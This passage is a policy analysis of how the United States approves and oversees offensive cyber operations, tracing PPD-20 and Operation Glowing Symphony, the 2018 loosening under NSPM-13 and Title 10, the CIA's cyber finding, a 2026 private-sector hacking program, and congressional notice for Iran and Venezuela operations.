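The directive did not rank these factors or set a limit on acceptable risk. The factor about norms reflects a worry Obama had already raised during Operation Olympic Games.

The government also had to get the consent of any country where it expected effects, with three exceptions. The president could approve a military action that included cyber operations without that consent, the government could act in self-defense and notify the country afterwards, and the president could waive consent in a particular case if the need was great enough.

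An agency could act without otherwise required presidential approval only in an emergency and only for defense. If an attack was about to kill people or do lasting damage to critical infrastructure, the secretary of defense could order a response at once. The response had to be nonlethal, no larger than necessary and unlikely to have significant consequences, and the secretary had to report it to the president as soon as feasible. The threat had to be imminent, so a foreign weapons project still years from completion would not have qualified.

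Policy disputes went first to a working group run by the National Security Council staff. Those it could not settle went to a more senior committee, then to the Deputies Committee (the departments' second-ranking officials), and finally to the Principals Committee (cabinet members). No agency had a veto, but the directive set no deadline for settling objections, so an agency could delay an operation by objecting to it.

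### Glowing Symphony from proposal to approval

The best-documented case is Operation Glowing Symphony, Cyber Command's 2016 campaign against the online propaganda of the Islamic State, the jihadist group that then held parts of Iraq and Syria. *US Cyber Command's First Decade* (Warner 2020) recounts that the command had attacked the group's servers before, but new ones appeared almost immediately. Planners then learned that the group ran its media through a handful of accounts and servers. They proposed to take over all of them at once, lock out the administrators and delete the content.

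Cyber Command already had authority to support the war in Iraq and Syria, but many of the servers were in other countries, where targets required coordination with other agencies and White House approval. The name of the authority it used is blacked out in its reports, but the steps it describes match the PPD-20 procedure.

The timeline in Martelle (2018), *Joint Task Force ARES and Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY*, dates the planners' concept of operations to September 12, 2016. According to U.S. Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM 30-Day Assessment of Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY*, the command sent the proposal to partner agencies and explained it to the State Department by video link. The assessment also reports that the task force hosted a conference that answered some of the agencies' concerns, that a targeting board confirmed the Islamic State was a valid military target, and that the package went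 to the Justice Department.

According to U.S. Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM 120-Day Assessment of Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY*, each offensive mission needed a concept of operations, a legal review, an assessment of its political and military effects, and an estimate of the intelligence it would gain or lose. A 2007 agreement also required the command to check its targets against other agencies' operations.

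At least one agency then filed a formal "non-concur", an objection on the record. The command's leaders resolved only some of the objections in talks with their counterparts. Admiral Michael Rogers, who led both Cyber Command and the NSA, took the rest to Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter. Carter had pressed for the campaign, but the dispute still went to the Deputies and Principals Committees. The committees met several times, and the planners changed the concept before Carter approved it. The authorizing order is dated November 8, eight weeks after the concept of operations.

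### The dispute over allies and intelligence

Nakashima (2017), in *U.S. military cyber operation to attack ISIS last year sparked heated debate*, reported that the Pentagon had listed about 35 countries outside Iraq and Syria that might be hosting ISIS material and did not plan to ask their permission. CIA director John Brennan, Secretary of State John Kerry, FBI director James Comey and the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, argued that the United States had to give notice, especially to allies. They feared that governments surprised by an American operation on their territory would cooperate less on terrorism and law enforcement.

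Carter, Rogers and General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, answered that their existing authority did not require notice and that the operation would cause no collateral harm. They also argued that a warning could leak, alerting the Islamic State and helping other adversaries discover Cyber Command's methods. Germany was the hardest case because it was a close ally and Edward Snowden's disclosures had revealed that the NSA had intercepted Chancellor Angela Merkel's calls.

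Cyber Command later noted, with some irritation, that the operation had needed approval even though the command's own estimate found no collateral effects. Such an estimate does not measure whether a friendly government will feel deceived, and PPD-20 treated harm to foreign policy as a consequence in its own right, so the objectors had a legitimate point even if the estimate was perfect.

In the end the United States notified about 15 countries and acted in only five or six. It is unclear how much of this reduction the review caused, since the original list covered countries that might have had relevant servers, and some may have turned out not to matter.

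The other dispute was over intelligence, because deleting an account also prevents spies from learning anything more by watching it. Volz (2020), in *How a Military Cyber Operation to Disrupt Islamic State Spurred a Debate*, quoted a former official who called parts of the argument "a classic debate of collect vs destroy" and said the question was how far the operation should go, rather than whether it should happen.

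Carter was dismissive of this objection. In an October 2017 essay quoted in Federal Times' *How CYBERCOM's efforts against ISIS have changed* (2017), he wrote that the intelligence community "tended to delay or try to prevent" the use of Cyber Command's tools. He thought this would have been understandable if the agencies had been producing a steady supply of useful intelligence, but he said they were not. He was equally critical of Cyber Command, which he said "never really produced any effective cyber weapons or techniques".

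### What the delay cost

The Pentagon had planned to start at the end of September, so the launch slipped by at least five weeks. Cyber Command wrote in an assessment that the time spent negotiating the objections had prevented it from doing something, redacted in the text, "as originally designed". It was also coordinating the operation with the offensive to retake the Iraqi city of Mosul, which began in mid-October, so it may have missed an opportunity there. But it concluded in the same assessment that the agencies had settled their objections in a way that respected their interests and preserved the timing needed for "the desired effect".

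How much five weeks mattered also depends on what the operation achieved. Cyber Command judged that it had taken up the group's time and resources. About a month after the launch, intelligence analysts concluded that the effect was short-lived at best, because the group restored the material or moved it to new servers. A former defense official told Nakashima that the two sides used different standards, since the military counted a temporary disruption as a success and the analysts looked for lasting damage.

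Outside evidence does not settle the question. Martelle points to a study that found English-language extremist activity on Twitter dropped markedly in November 2016 and had not recovered by the following April. But Evan Kohlmann of the research firm Flashpoint saw a dip in the group's propaganda releases from mid-October, before the operation began, and noted that many of its media workers were dying in the war. I would not put much weight on either series, because the fighting and the hacking happened at the same time and neither researcher could separate their effects.

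### The complaint that any agency could stall an operation

Cyber Command mainly objected that the procedure suited single, carefully prepared strikes, while its targets kept moving. Its staff described the meetings and briefings for Glowing Symphony as "extremely in-depth and time consuming" and doubted they could repeat them for every action. They wanted a quicker way to settle objections. Senator John McCain, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, had complained in 2015 that adversaries saw the American response to cyberattacks as "timid and ineffectual".

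The records support part of this complaint. One objection was enough to send a plan up to the cabinet, even when the military expected no collateral damage. But according to the command's 30-day assessment, the policy of taking an agency's objection to the secretary of defense had been used only once, for Glowing Symphony. Either such deadlocks were rare, or planners withdrew or avoided proposals they expected other agencies to oppose.

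Cyber Command caused some of the trouble itself. A briefing published by the National Security Archive shows that participants were still using an old version of the mission checklist on November 9, hours after the operations center had updated it. The command also lacked the capacity to handle the terabytes of data it captured, according to CyberScoop's *Top Secret documents show Cyber Command's growing pains*.

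PPD-20 partly addressed the repeated paperwork by calling for policy decisions broad enough to guide later proposals with the same methods and risks. A decision on Glowing Symphony could have covered similar takedowns, so that only operations that raised new problems needed the full review.

### Operations shelved over side effects

Fear of side effects had stopped cyberattacks well before PPD-20. In 2003 the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies planned to freeze billions of dollars in Saddam Hussein's bank accounts before the invasion of Iraq, so that he could not pay his troops. *U.S. Weighs Risks of Civilian Harm in Cyberwarfare* (Markoff and Shanker, 2009) quoted a former Pentagon official who was sure the plan would have worked and said "we had the tools". But officials in President George W. Bush's administration worried that the damage would spread through the Middle East to Europe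 and perhaps the United States, and the plan was never approved.

The administration did approve an attack on Iraq's military and government communications. The attack combined bombing and jamming with digital attacks on telephone networks, and it temporarily disrupted service in neighboring countries that shared Iraq's satellite and cellphone systems. Officials considered this damage acceptable. In the late 1990s, an American attack on a Serbian telecommunications network had accidentally hampered the Intelsat satellite system for several days.

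Attacks on shared networks had spread in these two cases, so the fears about the banks look reasonable, but the cases do not prove that the bank attack would have caused a financial crisis. John Arquilla of the Naval Postgraduate School thought policymakers were far too sensitive to damage from cyberweapons compared with damage from bombs. Herbert Lin, who had written a report on offensive cyberwarfare for the National Research Council, replied in effect that an attacker who does not know what a computer does "could do something bad".

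All of this evidence comes from case reports, which undercount operations that stopped quietly because a rejected proposal may leave only a classified memo, without the victims, orders and later assessments that an attack may leave. One senior officer told Markoff and Shanker that concern about side effects had held back "a number of proposed missions", but named none. Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, Michael Daniel, had his staff prepare options against Russia in 2016, some of them clandestine, before he was told to stand down. The public knows of this from a book and from his Senate testimony, reported in TheBlaze's *Obama's cyber chief confirms he was told to stand down* (2018).

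*US had cyberattack plan if Iran nuclear dispute led to conflict* (Mazetti and Sanger, 2016) described Nitro Zeus, a plan to disable Iran's air defenses, communications and parts of its power grid if diplomacy failed and war followed. The government shelved the plan because the 2015 nuclear agreement had reduced the need for it, so the decision does not show that review worked.

### Whether the review was worth the delay

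In CyberScoop's *PPD-20 elimination opens arguments over how U.S. should conduct offensive hacking operations*, Jason Healey, who had worked on cyber defense in Bush's White House, said a looser process could lead to hitting the wrong target, setting off a cascade of damage, or unknowingly attacking during a diplomatic negotiation. The third mistake is the best argument for including other agencies, because a military planner may have no way of knowing about the talks. In the same article, Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Armed Services Committee, called the directive "ineffective" and hoped for faster responses to foreign hackers.

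Reviewers may have overestimated the risk of escalation. Borghard and Lonergan, who both worked at the Army Cyber Institute, argued in *What Do the Trump Administration's Changes to PPD-20 Mean* that cyberattacks seldom lead to rapid escalation, because a victim needs time to identify the attacker and may lack the right access or tools to strike back. Their argument does not cover the worries about allies and lost intelligence that held up Glowing Symphony, and they called the concern about intelligence valid.

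The objections to Glowing Symphony delayed it by several weeks and led the planners to change the concept and the government to warn some allies. These changes seem worth the delay for a campaign against propaganda that was likely to reappear anyway, but the same delay could ruin an operation that depends on a flaw the target may soon repair. Frustration over Glowing Symphony became one of the Trump administration's reasons for replacing PPD-20 with a faster procedure in 2018.

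## Faster approval for cyber operations, 2018 to 2026

Three separate changes in 2018 made American cyberattacks easier to approve. President Donald Trump signed NSPM-13, a memorandum that replaced PPD-20 and let the president delegate approval of military cyber operations to the secretary of defense. Congress passed a law that classed many secret military cyber operations as traditional military activities, which need no finding. Trump also signed a finding that reportedly let the CIA approve many of its own cyberattacks. A later president can cancel the memorandum or the finding without Congress, but not the law.

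### What NSPM-13 delegated

Trump signed NSPM-13 in August 2018, and its text is still secret. The *Washington Post* reported the next month that the military could now skip the long approval process if an operation stayed below the "use of force", or below a level that would cause death, destruction or significant economic harm. In March 2020, the Pentagon's general counsel, Paul Ney, said publicly that the memorandum let the president delegate "well-defined authorities" to the secretary of defense for urgent military operations in cyberspace, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

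Ney's wording suggests that the president delegates particular authorities to the secretary, who approves operations within them, and that the memorandum did not hand over everything below the threshold at once. For example, a president could authorize the secretary to disrupt one foreign group's networks before an election, and then the secretary could approve each attack on those networks without going back to the White House.

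Some form of review seems to have survived. *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, describes NSPM-13 as having its own review and approval process. The weight that process now gives to an objection from the State Department or the CIA is not public.

The reported threshold is also narrower than the old one. Under PPD-20, any operation likely to provoke significant retaliation or seriously harm foreign policy went to the president, even if it damaged nothing. Under the threshold the *Post* described, the secretary could approve an operation that would only enrage an ally. An operation that wrecked centrifuges, as Stuxnet did, would count as destruction and should still go to the president, but one that secretly falsified an engineer's test results, as fast16 did, might not.

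### Secret military operations without a finding

The defense authorization act for fiscal 2019, which Trump signed on August 13, 2018, rewrote section 394 of Title 10, the U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*. Under the new text, a clandestine military operation in cyberspace "shall be considered a traditional military activity" for the purposes of the covert action statute. The armed forces can therefore carry one out without a finding, on three conditions:

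- The president or the secretary of defense has authorized it.
- It is a military operation in cyberspace, or preparation for one, and the government intends to keep it hidden and unacknowledged.
- It is part of a military plan that the president or the secretary approved in anticipation of hostilities "or as directed by" either of them, or it deters or defends against attacks and malicious cyber activity aimed at the United States, or it supports "information related capabilities", a military term that covers deception and psychological operations.

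The words "or as directed by" are ambiguous. If they are read on their own, any operation the secretary directs meets the third condition, and the rest of that condition is redundant. Lawyers usually avoid readings that leave part of a law with no effect, but courts almost never hear cases about covert action, so the executive branch's reading is likely to prevail.

Even on a narrow reading, section 394 is looser than the explanation Congress gave in 1991. Under that explanation, a secret military activity qualified only if it was part of a larger operation that the government acknowledged or meant to acknowledge. Section 394 has no such requirement, and it affirms that the military may act in cyberspace "short of hostilities" and in areas where nobody is fighting. Cyber Command could therefore disable a foreign network in peacetime without the United States ever having to acknowledge any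 part of the operation.

The section covers only military operations. Stuxnet depended on the CIA's authority and on an engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence, and an operation with a similar mix of agencies would probably still need a finding today. The section also gives the purpose of these operations as defending the United States and its allies, though officials could claim that purpose for operations against most targets.

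Section 394 applies to operations that someone has "appropriately authorized", but it does not itself authorize any particular operation. NSPM-13 governs whether the president must give that authorization. Together, the law and the memorandum allow the secretary of defense, acting within a delegation from the president, to approve a secret cyberattack on a country at peace with the United States without the president reviewing the attack or the intelligence committees receiving a finding.

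The same act lets Cyber Command take proportional action in foreign networks if the president or the secretary determines that Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is conducting an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign" of cyberattacks against the United States. The action must be meant to disrupt and deter the attacks. Attempts to influence American elections can qualify as such a campaign. American officials have accused all four governments of hacking for years, so the condition is easy to meet.

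### Notice within 48 hours

Congress had already required faster reports in December 2017, eight months before it rewrote section 394. Under section 395 of the U.S. Code, the secretary of defense must notify the armed services and appropriations committees in writing no later than 48 hours after a "sensitive military cyber operation". The operation must be one that the armed forces carry out, and it must aim at an effect on a terrorist organization or a country that the United States is not openly fighting. In addition, officials must have rated at least one of the following as medium or high:

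- the estimated collateral effects, or the collateral effects that actually resulted
- the intelligence that the operation would gain or lose
- the probability of political retaliation
- the probability of detection, if the operation was meant to go unnoticed

The secretary may also report an operation that meets none of these tests. The notice rule does not apply to covert action, which is reported to the intelligence committees, or to training exercises that the affected countries have agreed to.

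The ratings come largely from the military's own planning documents, and agencies can disagree about them, as they did over Operation Glowing Symphony, the 2016 campaign against Islamic State propaganda. Under today's rules, that operation would not need a 48-hour notice whatever its rating, because the United States was openly at war with the Islamic State.

The secretary can wait to report an operation that officials rate as low on every measure until the quarterly briefing, which covers all military activity in cyberspace. The statute does not specify when the 48 hours begin for an attack that lasts months.

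Ali (2019) argued in *The Bloody Nose* that section 395 would not change the oversight of operations that prepare foreign networks for a later conventional attack. The section's text supports this, since it covers only actions "intended to achieve a cyber effect", and an intruder who breaks in and waits has not achieved one. The defense committees should hear of such intrusions at a quarterly briefing, by which time the intruders may already be in place.

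Section 396 requires notice within 48 hours after the military uses a cyber tool as a weapon, if its lawyers have approved the tool for that use. It also requires quarterly summaries of the lawyers' reviews. Like section 395, it exempts covert action.

### The CIA's cyber finding

The CIA's authority to carry out cyberattacks comes from a presidential finding, so neither NSPM-13 nor section 394 changed it. Yahoo News reported in July 2020 that Trump had signed a new finding in 2018, giving the agency powers it had sought since George W. Bush's presidency. A former official told Yahoo News that the CIA had since carried out at least a dozen operations from its wish list.

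*The CIA's new license to cyberattack*, an Axios article by the story's lead author, describes the finding. In some operations the CIA damaged infrastructure, and in others it stole data and released it online or through journalists, as Russian intelligence had done with the Democratic National Committee's emails in 2016. Former officials said the agency had attacked Iranian infrastructure throughout Trump's term and had published material from both Iran and Russia. The finding also named China and North Korea as targets.

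Under Obama, officials had discussed individual proposals for months or years. A former official said the CIA could now go "from idea to approval in weeks", and many proposals no longer went to the National Security Council. An executive order requires the council to make a recommendation on every proposed covert action, but the administration may have treated the finding as the proposal and the operations under it as details.

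The 2018 finding also loosened the restriction on wiping or publishing the data of foreign banks. Previous administrations had refused to do this because other states might retaliate against American banks, and Treasury officials had objected especially strongly. Under the finding, the CIA also needed less evidence to attack a charity, media organization or religious institution that it suspected of working for a hostile intelligence service.

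If the CIA decides such cases internally, Treasury may have no chance to object to an attack on a bank. Outside advice is useful in bank cases because the CIA would have little reason to know how a foreign government might retaliate against the American financial system.

The covert action statute still applied, so the president should have given the intelligence committees the finding and reported any significant new undertaking under it. A destructive attack on Russian or Chinese infrastructure would probably count as one, because a leak could seriously damage relations with either country. It is not public whether Trump reported any of the operations individually, or whether the finding is still in force.

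The table compares the rules before and after the changes of 2018.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of military cyberattacks | Review by several agencies under PPD-20, with disputes going up to the cabinet; the president approved anything likely to have significant consequences | The secretary of defense, within authority the president delegates under NSPM-13; reportedly not for the use of force, death, destruction or significant economic harm |
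| Finding for secret military cyberattacks | Uncertain, because it depended on the tests Congress had explained in 1991 | Not needed if the operation meets the conditions of section 394 |
| Approval of the CIA's cyberattacks | A finding, plus White House review of individual proposals that could take months or years | A broad finding, under which the CIA reportedly approves many operations itself, some within weeks |

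Some officials told the same reporter that these changes were part of a natural evolution and that a Democratic president would have approved many of them too. The Biden administration later gave this view some support.

### Congress waits for the rules, and Biden reviews them

Congress did not see NSPM-13 when Trump signed it. In February 2019 Adam Smith, the Democratic chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, and Mac Thornberry, its senior Republican, signed a letter asking Trump for the memorandum. Representative Jim Langevin, who also signed the letter, said the administration took more than 17 months to provide the documents Congress needed for oversight.

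During those months the defense committees could receive notices of individual operations but could not check whether the official who approved an operation had the authority to do so. Congress eventually demanded the memorandum in the defense act for fiscal 2020. After reading the memorandum, Langevin said he was "now more confident that the necessary checks are in place". He had been pressing the administration for a year, so his reaction is some evidence that NSPM-13 contains real limits.

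The same act created a lasting requirement for the secretary of defense to tell the armed services committees within 15 days whenever the president delegates authority over military cyber operations. The secretary must also report, within 15 days, each concept of operations, or outline plan, that he or she approves under that authority, including its objectives and the countries where it may apply. If the military prepares an attack for more than 15 days after the secretary approves the plan, the committees should learn of the plan early enough to object before the attack, which the 48-hour rule does not allow.

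An annual report is also due by March 1. It covers every named cyber operation of the previous year, except those Congress has already heard about, and describes each operation's purpose, methods, targets and impact. Langevin asked for measures of success beyond the number of operations. The report does not have to assess whether an operation achieved its purpose or how the adversary reacted.

President Joe Biden's administration reviewed NSPM-13 in 2022. According to Suzanne Smalley of CyberScoop, the State Department wanted more say over operations that passed through other countries' networks, the issue that had divided the agencies over Glowing Symphony. The Pentagon resisted. By November, Smalley reported, Biden was about to approve a revised version that let the Pentagon keep most of its powers. The government has not published the revision, so outsiders cannot tell how much the State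 Department gained.

### Defense acts since 2020

Congress has since extended the military's authority to new targets. The 2018 provision named four countries, but the defense authorization act for fiscal 2023 covers any foreign power that wages a sustained campaign of cyberattacks on the American government or on critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. The president may authorize Cyber Command to respond to such a campaign in foreign networks. The act for fiscal 2024 allows the secretary of defense to conduct cyber operations against Mexican criminal organizations that smuggle drugs, weapons or people across the border. The secretary must coordinate with other American agencies but has to consult Mexico only "as appropriate".

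For fiscal 2026, Congress mostly gave Cyber Command more money. Akin Gump's *Cyber Protections Set to Advance in Must-Pass Defense Legislation* lists about $73 million for cyberspace operations, roughly $30 million for unspecified activities, and measures on cloud security and contractors' defenses, none of which affects who approves a cyberattack.

The defense authorization bill for fiscal 2027 could let civilian contractors carry out part of a cyber operation. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version 44 to 12 on June 4, 2026, and the Senate committee approved its own 18 to 9 on June 12, MeriTalk reported. The Senate committee's version included a trial program in which contractors would break into foreign systems from their own equipment, under Cyber Command's direction, but could not cause damage. The two chambers still had to negotiate whether to keep the provision.

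Breaking Defense's *SASC advances provision to allow contractor cyber operations* (2026) explains the appeal of using contractors. Breaking into a well-defended system can take months or years, and someone then has to maintain access as the owner repairs flaws. Herbert Lin of Stanford University said the military's answer is to penetrate "everything that the president might want to attack", which is more than Cyber Command can manage alone. Some experts believe China has ten times as many cyber personnel.

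Former Cyber Command lawyers disagreed about the risk. Kurt Sanger compared secret access to unlocking a door without permission, a minor trespass that was unlikely to provoke anyone. Gary Brown warned that contractors who attack from their own equipment could become legitimate military targets, and that the program might weaken protections the United States had long promoted for civilian infrastructure. Sanger's comparison works only if the foreign government knows that the intruder will do nothing beyond gaining access. It usually cannot know this, so Brown's concern is more serious.

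### Private companies against foreign criminals

Two months after the Senate committee's vote, Trump allowed companies to do more than gain access, though against criminals rather than governments. *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a White House memorandum he signed on August 12, created a program in which vetted American companies may spy on foreign criminal groups' computers and disrupt or destroy them. Trump had already ordered agencies in March to do more against online fraud and other cybercrime.

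American law generally forbids companies to "hack back", or break into their attackers' computers. Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to 'Hack Back'* (2026) uses that term for the program, while Wiley Rein's alert says the memorandum does not authorize hacking back. Wiley Rein's reading is closer to the text, because a company may act only on the government's behalf and under its supervision. The memorandum describes the work as part of federal law enforcement's "lawful investigatory, protective, or intelligence operations". That wording closely follows an exception in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

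An operation begins when a company proposes an attack on a group responsible for threats. The company can base its proposal on information it gets through contracts with private businesses, such as banks. Two executive directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security, must coordinate on each proposal, review the operation and approve it in writing before the company acts. The procedures must also include checks that the plan does not interfere with the work of the military, the intelligence agencies or the State and Treasury Departments.

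The memorandum allows the departments to require each company to post a bond of at least $1 million, which the company forfeits if it breaks its contract. The departments don't have to require the bond, though Wiley Rein treats it as mandatory. A million dollars would deter a small firm more than a large one, and the amount isn't tied to the damage a mistake could do.

The program excludes foreign governments as targets. A group qualifies only if it commits cybercrime against Americans or American interests and is neither part of a foreign government nor "wholly operated" under the direction of one. Officials must assume a group is independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. Activity aimed at Americans needs whatever authorization the law requires, such as a court order, before the directors approve it. A company that finds it has mistakenly hit an American or a computer in the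 United States must stop and report it.

The presumption of independence makes it easier to attack a group with partial state backing. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *The Russian hurdle in Trump's new offensive cyber program* that criminal hackers in Russia are hard to distinguish from the government. Steptoe, another law firm, describes a similar problem in Southeast Asia, where American authorities have accused politicians of profiting from online scam centers and protecting them. If a company attacked a gang that Washington considers private, the gang's protectors could regard the attack as a hostile act by the United States.

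The directors may not approve an operation likely to cause death or serious injury, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. The memorandum calls these "Critical Outcomes", and a company must alert the government at once if it comes to believe that an approved operation may produce one. Unlike the reported threshold in NSPM-13, the list does not include significant economic harm. If criminals rented space on a foreign company's servers and an attack shut down thousands of innocent businesses there, the directors would not necessarily have broken the rule by approving it.

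The memorandum has no provision for notifying Congress. The directors' first report is due after 180 days, in February 2027, and goes to the president's homeland security adviser and the national cyber director. The 48-hour rule in section 395 covers only the armed forces. The government could argue that it needs no finding because the covert action statute excludes traditional law enforcement, but destructive hacking by private companies could hardly be called traditional. Most operations against fraud gangs would probably fall outside the statute anyway, because their aim is to stop crime rather than to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad.

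The directors had 60 days, until October 11, 2026, to write operating procedures, and no operation may go ahead without them. Four days after the deadline, DiMolfetta reported that the administration was still preparing to staff the program's leadership. The government has not published any procedures, but some may exist in secret, since the memorandum has a classified annex that governs parts of them.

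*The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, from CSIS, a Washington research institute, warned in August that the memorandum lacked details that would "make or break the effort". Bailey (2026) doubted in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble* that executives at the companies able to act on a large scale would accept such poorly defined legal and operational risks. If Bailey is right, the program will attract mainly smaller firms, which have less to lose and may be less able to contain a mistake.

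Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had said earlier in the year that he was not talking about companies "engaging in a cyber offensive campaign", according to CyberScoop. By the end of September he was defending the program, arguing that letting businesses help deter cybercrime would benefit all Americans (Geller, 2026, *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics*).

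### Deterrence and escalation since 2018

Supporters of faster approval expect adversaries to hold back if they know that the United States can respond quickly. Critics fear that adversaries will respond with more attacks on the United States, which depends heavily on vulnerable networks.

Borghard and Lonergan argued in 2018 that the critics were probably too worried. They wrote that a quick reply faces practical obstacles, and that cyberattacks cause less destruction and fear than bombs, so leaders feel less pressure to retaliate. They added that American military strength should discourage an adversary from answering a cyberattack with conventional force, but conceded that it might push the adversary toward some other unconventional response. They recommended standing rules of engagement to set Cyber Command's limits in advance. Their article appeared before any operations under the new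 rules could test their argument.

The first known test came within three months, on the day of the November 2018 midterm elections. The *Washington Post* later reported that Cyber Command had cut off internet access that day at the Internet Research Agency, a St. Petersburg company that had spread propaganda during the 2016 campaign. Senator Mike Rounds credited the command with preventing serious interference. Thomas Rid, a scholar of information warfare, thought the attack was more of an annoyance than a lasting deterrent. No serious Russian retaliation became public.

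In June 2019 Iran shot down an American drone. Trump called off an airstrike at the last moment but let a cyberattack go ahead. According to the *New York Times*, the cyberattack wiped a database that Iran's Revolutionary Guards had used to plan attacks on oil tankers. Officials said Iranian hacking continued at about the same rate afterwards. In September drones and missiles struck Saudi oil facilities, and the United States blamed Iran. The cyberattack therefore did not lead to escalation online, but it also did not deter Iran from using force elsewhere. Because Trump made the decision himself, this case is only weak evidence about the effects of delegating approval.

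In autumn 2020 Cyber Command disrupted TrickBot, a network of hijacked computers that criminals used to spread ransomware. Officials did not expect the effect to be permanent, and TrickBot's operators soon began to rebuild. Like Glowing Symphony, the attack temporarily set back its target at low cost.

Evidence for broader deterrence is weak. In December 2020 investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had spent months inside the networks of several federal agencies after entering through software made by SolarWinds. In February 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese hackers had kept access to some critical infrastructure for at least five years, apparently to prepare for sabotage in a conflict. That period began soon after the new rules took effect. Nobody can know whether Russia and China would have done more under the old rules, but faster approval did not deter these intrusions.

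The public cases thus support Borghard and Lonergan on escalation better than the claim about deterrence, but they are a small and favorable sample. Most temporarily disrupted a propaganda company, a criminal network or a single military database, and an attack on something a government considered vital might provoke a very different response. The public evidence also leaves out most of the CIA's dozen or more operations, some of which were destructive.

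Another risk of faster approval is that a president may not know what the military is doing in his name. In June 2019 the *New York Times* reported that the United States had placed potentially crippling code inside Russia's electric power grid. Two officials believed that Trump had received no detailed briefing on it. Others described a reluctance to tell him because he might cancel the operation or discuss it with foreign officials. They added that the new law did not require a briefing, because it treated such work as traditional military activity. Trump denied the report and called its publication "a virtual act of treason". If the officials were right, the president's subordinates chose to risk a confrontation with a nuclear power and kept the details from the one person voters could hold responsible.

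## Who in Congress was told about Iran and Venezuela, 2025 and 2026

Between June 2025 and February 2026, President Trump ordered two attacks on Iran, authorized covert action in Venezuela, had the CIA bomb a dock there and sent troops to seize the country's president. Leaders of Congress are known to have received advance notice of only one of these operations, the war with Iran that began on February 28, 2026, which was also the hardest to keep secret.

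| Date | Operation | Legal route | Who in Congress heard, and when | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 21, 2025 | Strikes on three Iranian nuclear sites | Open military action | The Gang of Eight had no advance notice as a group | The Senate refused to take up a resolution against further strikes |
| October 2025, when Trump confirmed it | CIA finding on Venezuela | Covert action | The law required notice to the intelligence committees or the Gang of Eight; who heard, and when, is not clear | No known change to the finding |
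| December 24, 2025 | CIA drone strike on a Venezuelan dock | Apparently covert action under the finding | Not clear | No known response aimed at this strike |
| January 3, 2026 | Capture of President Nicolás Maduro | Open military action, which the administration called law enforcement | Some leaders once the raid had begun; the Gang of Eight on January 5; both chambers on January 7 | The Senate advanced a resolution against further action, then defeated it |
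| February 28, 2026 | Start of the war with Iran | Open military action | The Gang of Eight on February 24; seven of the eight again just before the strikes; the armed services committees after they began | Both chambers passed a resolution against the war in June, without the force of law |

### Open strikes and the War Powers Resolution

The attacks on Iran and the Maduro raid needed no presidential finding because the government did not intend to hide its role. The Gang of Eight has a legal right to notice only of covert action, and briefing its members before an open strike is a custom.

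Open military action falls under the War Powers Resolution, which Congress passed in 1973 over President Richard Nixon's veto. It applies when the armed forces enter hostilities or a situation where fighting is clearly imminent. The president must consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance" and send a report within 48 hours. Unless Congress authorizes the operation, the president must end it within 60 days of the report or its due date, whichever is earlier, according to the legal scholar Scott Anderson's *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* (2026). The president can add up to 30 days by certifying that the troops need more time to withdraw safely.

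The covert action law gives a few members of Congress early notice of an operation that may continue indefinitely. The War Powers Resolution gives all of Congress notice later, but it also sets a deadline and lets opponents force a vote. Because the resolution mentions only the armed forces, a CIA drone strike apparently neither requires a report under it nor triggers the deadline.

A short attack can end before notice to Congress or a vote there can affect it. According to the Washington Examiner's *Rubio alerted Gang of Eight before Iran attack* (2026), the eight leaders were not notified before the June 2025 strikes. The Senate then rejected a motion to bring a resolution against further strikes to the floor, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. and Israeli Military Operations Against Iran* (2026) records.

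### The Venezuela finding and the dock

In October 2025, shortly after the *New York Times* reported it, Trump confirmed that he had authorized the CIA to carry out covert action in Venezuela. Presidents rarely admit to authorizing covert action. According to WBHM's *Trump confirms the CIA is conducting covert operations inside Venezuela*, he said he did so because Venezuela had emptied its prisons into the United States and because drugs were arriving from there by sea. He would not say whether the CIA could act against Maduro.

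Senator Jeanne Shaheen, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, complained that the campaign had "no transparency, oversight or apparent guardrails". In 1980 her committee lost its right to receive reports on covert action, so her complaint does not show that Trump kept the finding from the intelligence committees.

Mick Mulroy, a former CIA paramilitary officer, told the BBC in *How CIA deployment gives Trump no 'limitations' on Venezuela action* that there "really isn't any limitations" on such an authorization. That is an overstatement, because a president can make a finding very broad but cannot use it to set aside a federal statute. Just Security listed propaganda, cyberattacks and payments to provoke a coup among the actions the Venezuela finding might cover. The article also questioned the stated purpose, because only a small part of the cocaine and almost none of the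 fentanyl entering the United States passes through Venezuela. The intelligence committees could have pressed the administration on that purpose, since the law entitles them to any material they request about a covert action, including its legal basis.

The CIA's drone hit the dock on December 24, in the first known American attack on Venezuelan territory, according to The Intercept's *CIA Was Behind Venezuela Drone Strike, Source Says* (2025). Sources told CNN that officials believed a gang stored drugs there and that nobody was present, according to a report reproduced by Airwars, which tracks civilian casualties. Two days after the strike, Trump told a radio interviewer that the United States had knocked out a "big facility where ships come from". He later declined to say whether the CIA or the military had carried out the attack.

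AP's *CIA behind strike at Venezuelan dock* (2025) suggested that Trump may have chosen the CIA because lawmakers would scrutinize its strike less than a military one. Although the rules on advance notice are stricter for covert action, members who receive a finding cannot discuss it in public. An open military strike on land would also have given opponents of the campaign a stronger case for a vote under the War Powers Resolution.

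Accounts differ on whether the military helped. Two of CNN's sources said special operations forces had provided intelligence, but a Special Operations Command spokesperson told AP they had given no support of any kind. If they did help, the armed services committees had a stronger claim to be told.

Trump's public remarks also fit badly with a hidden American role, since he had confirmed the program two months before the strike and hinted at the strike within two days. But he still had to report the operation to Congress, because a finding was the CIA's only evident authority for bombing a foreign port.

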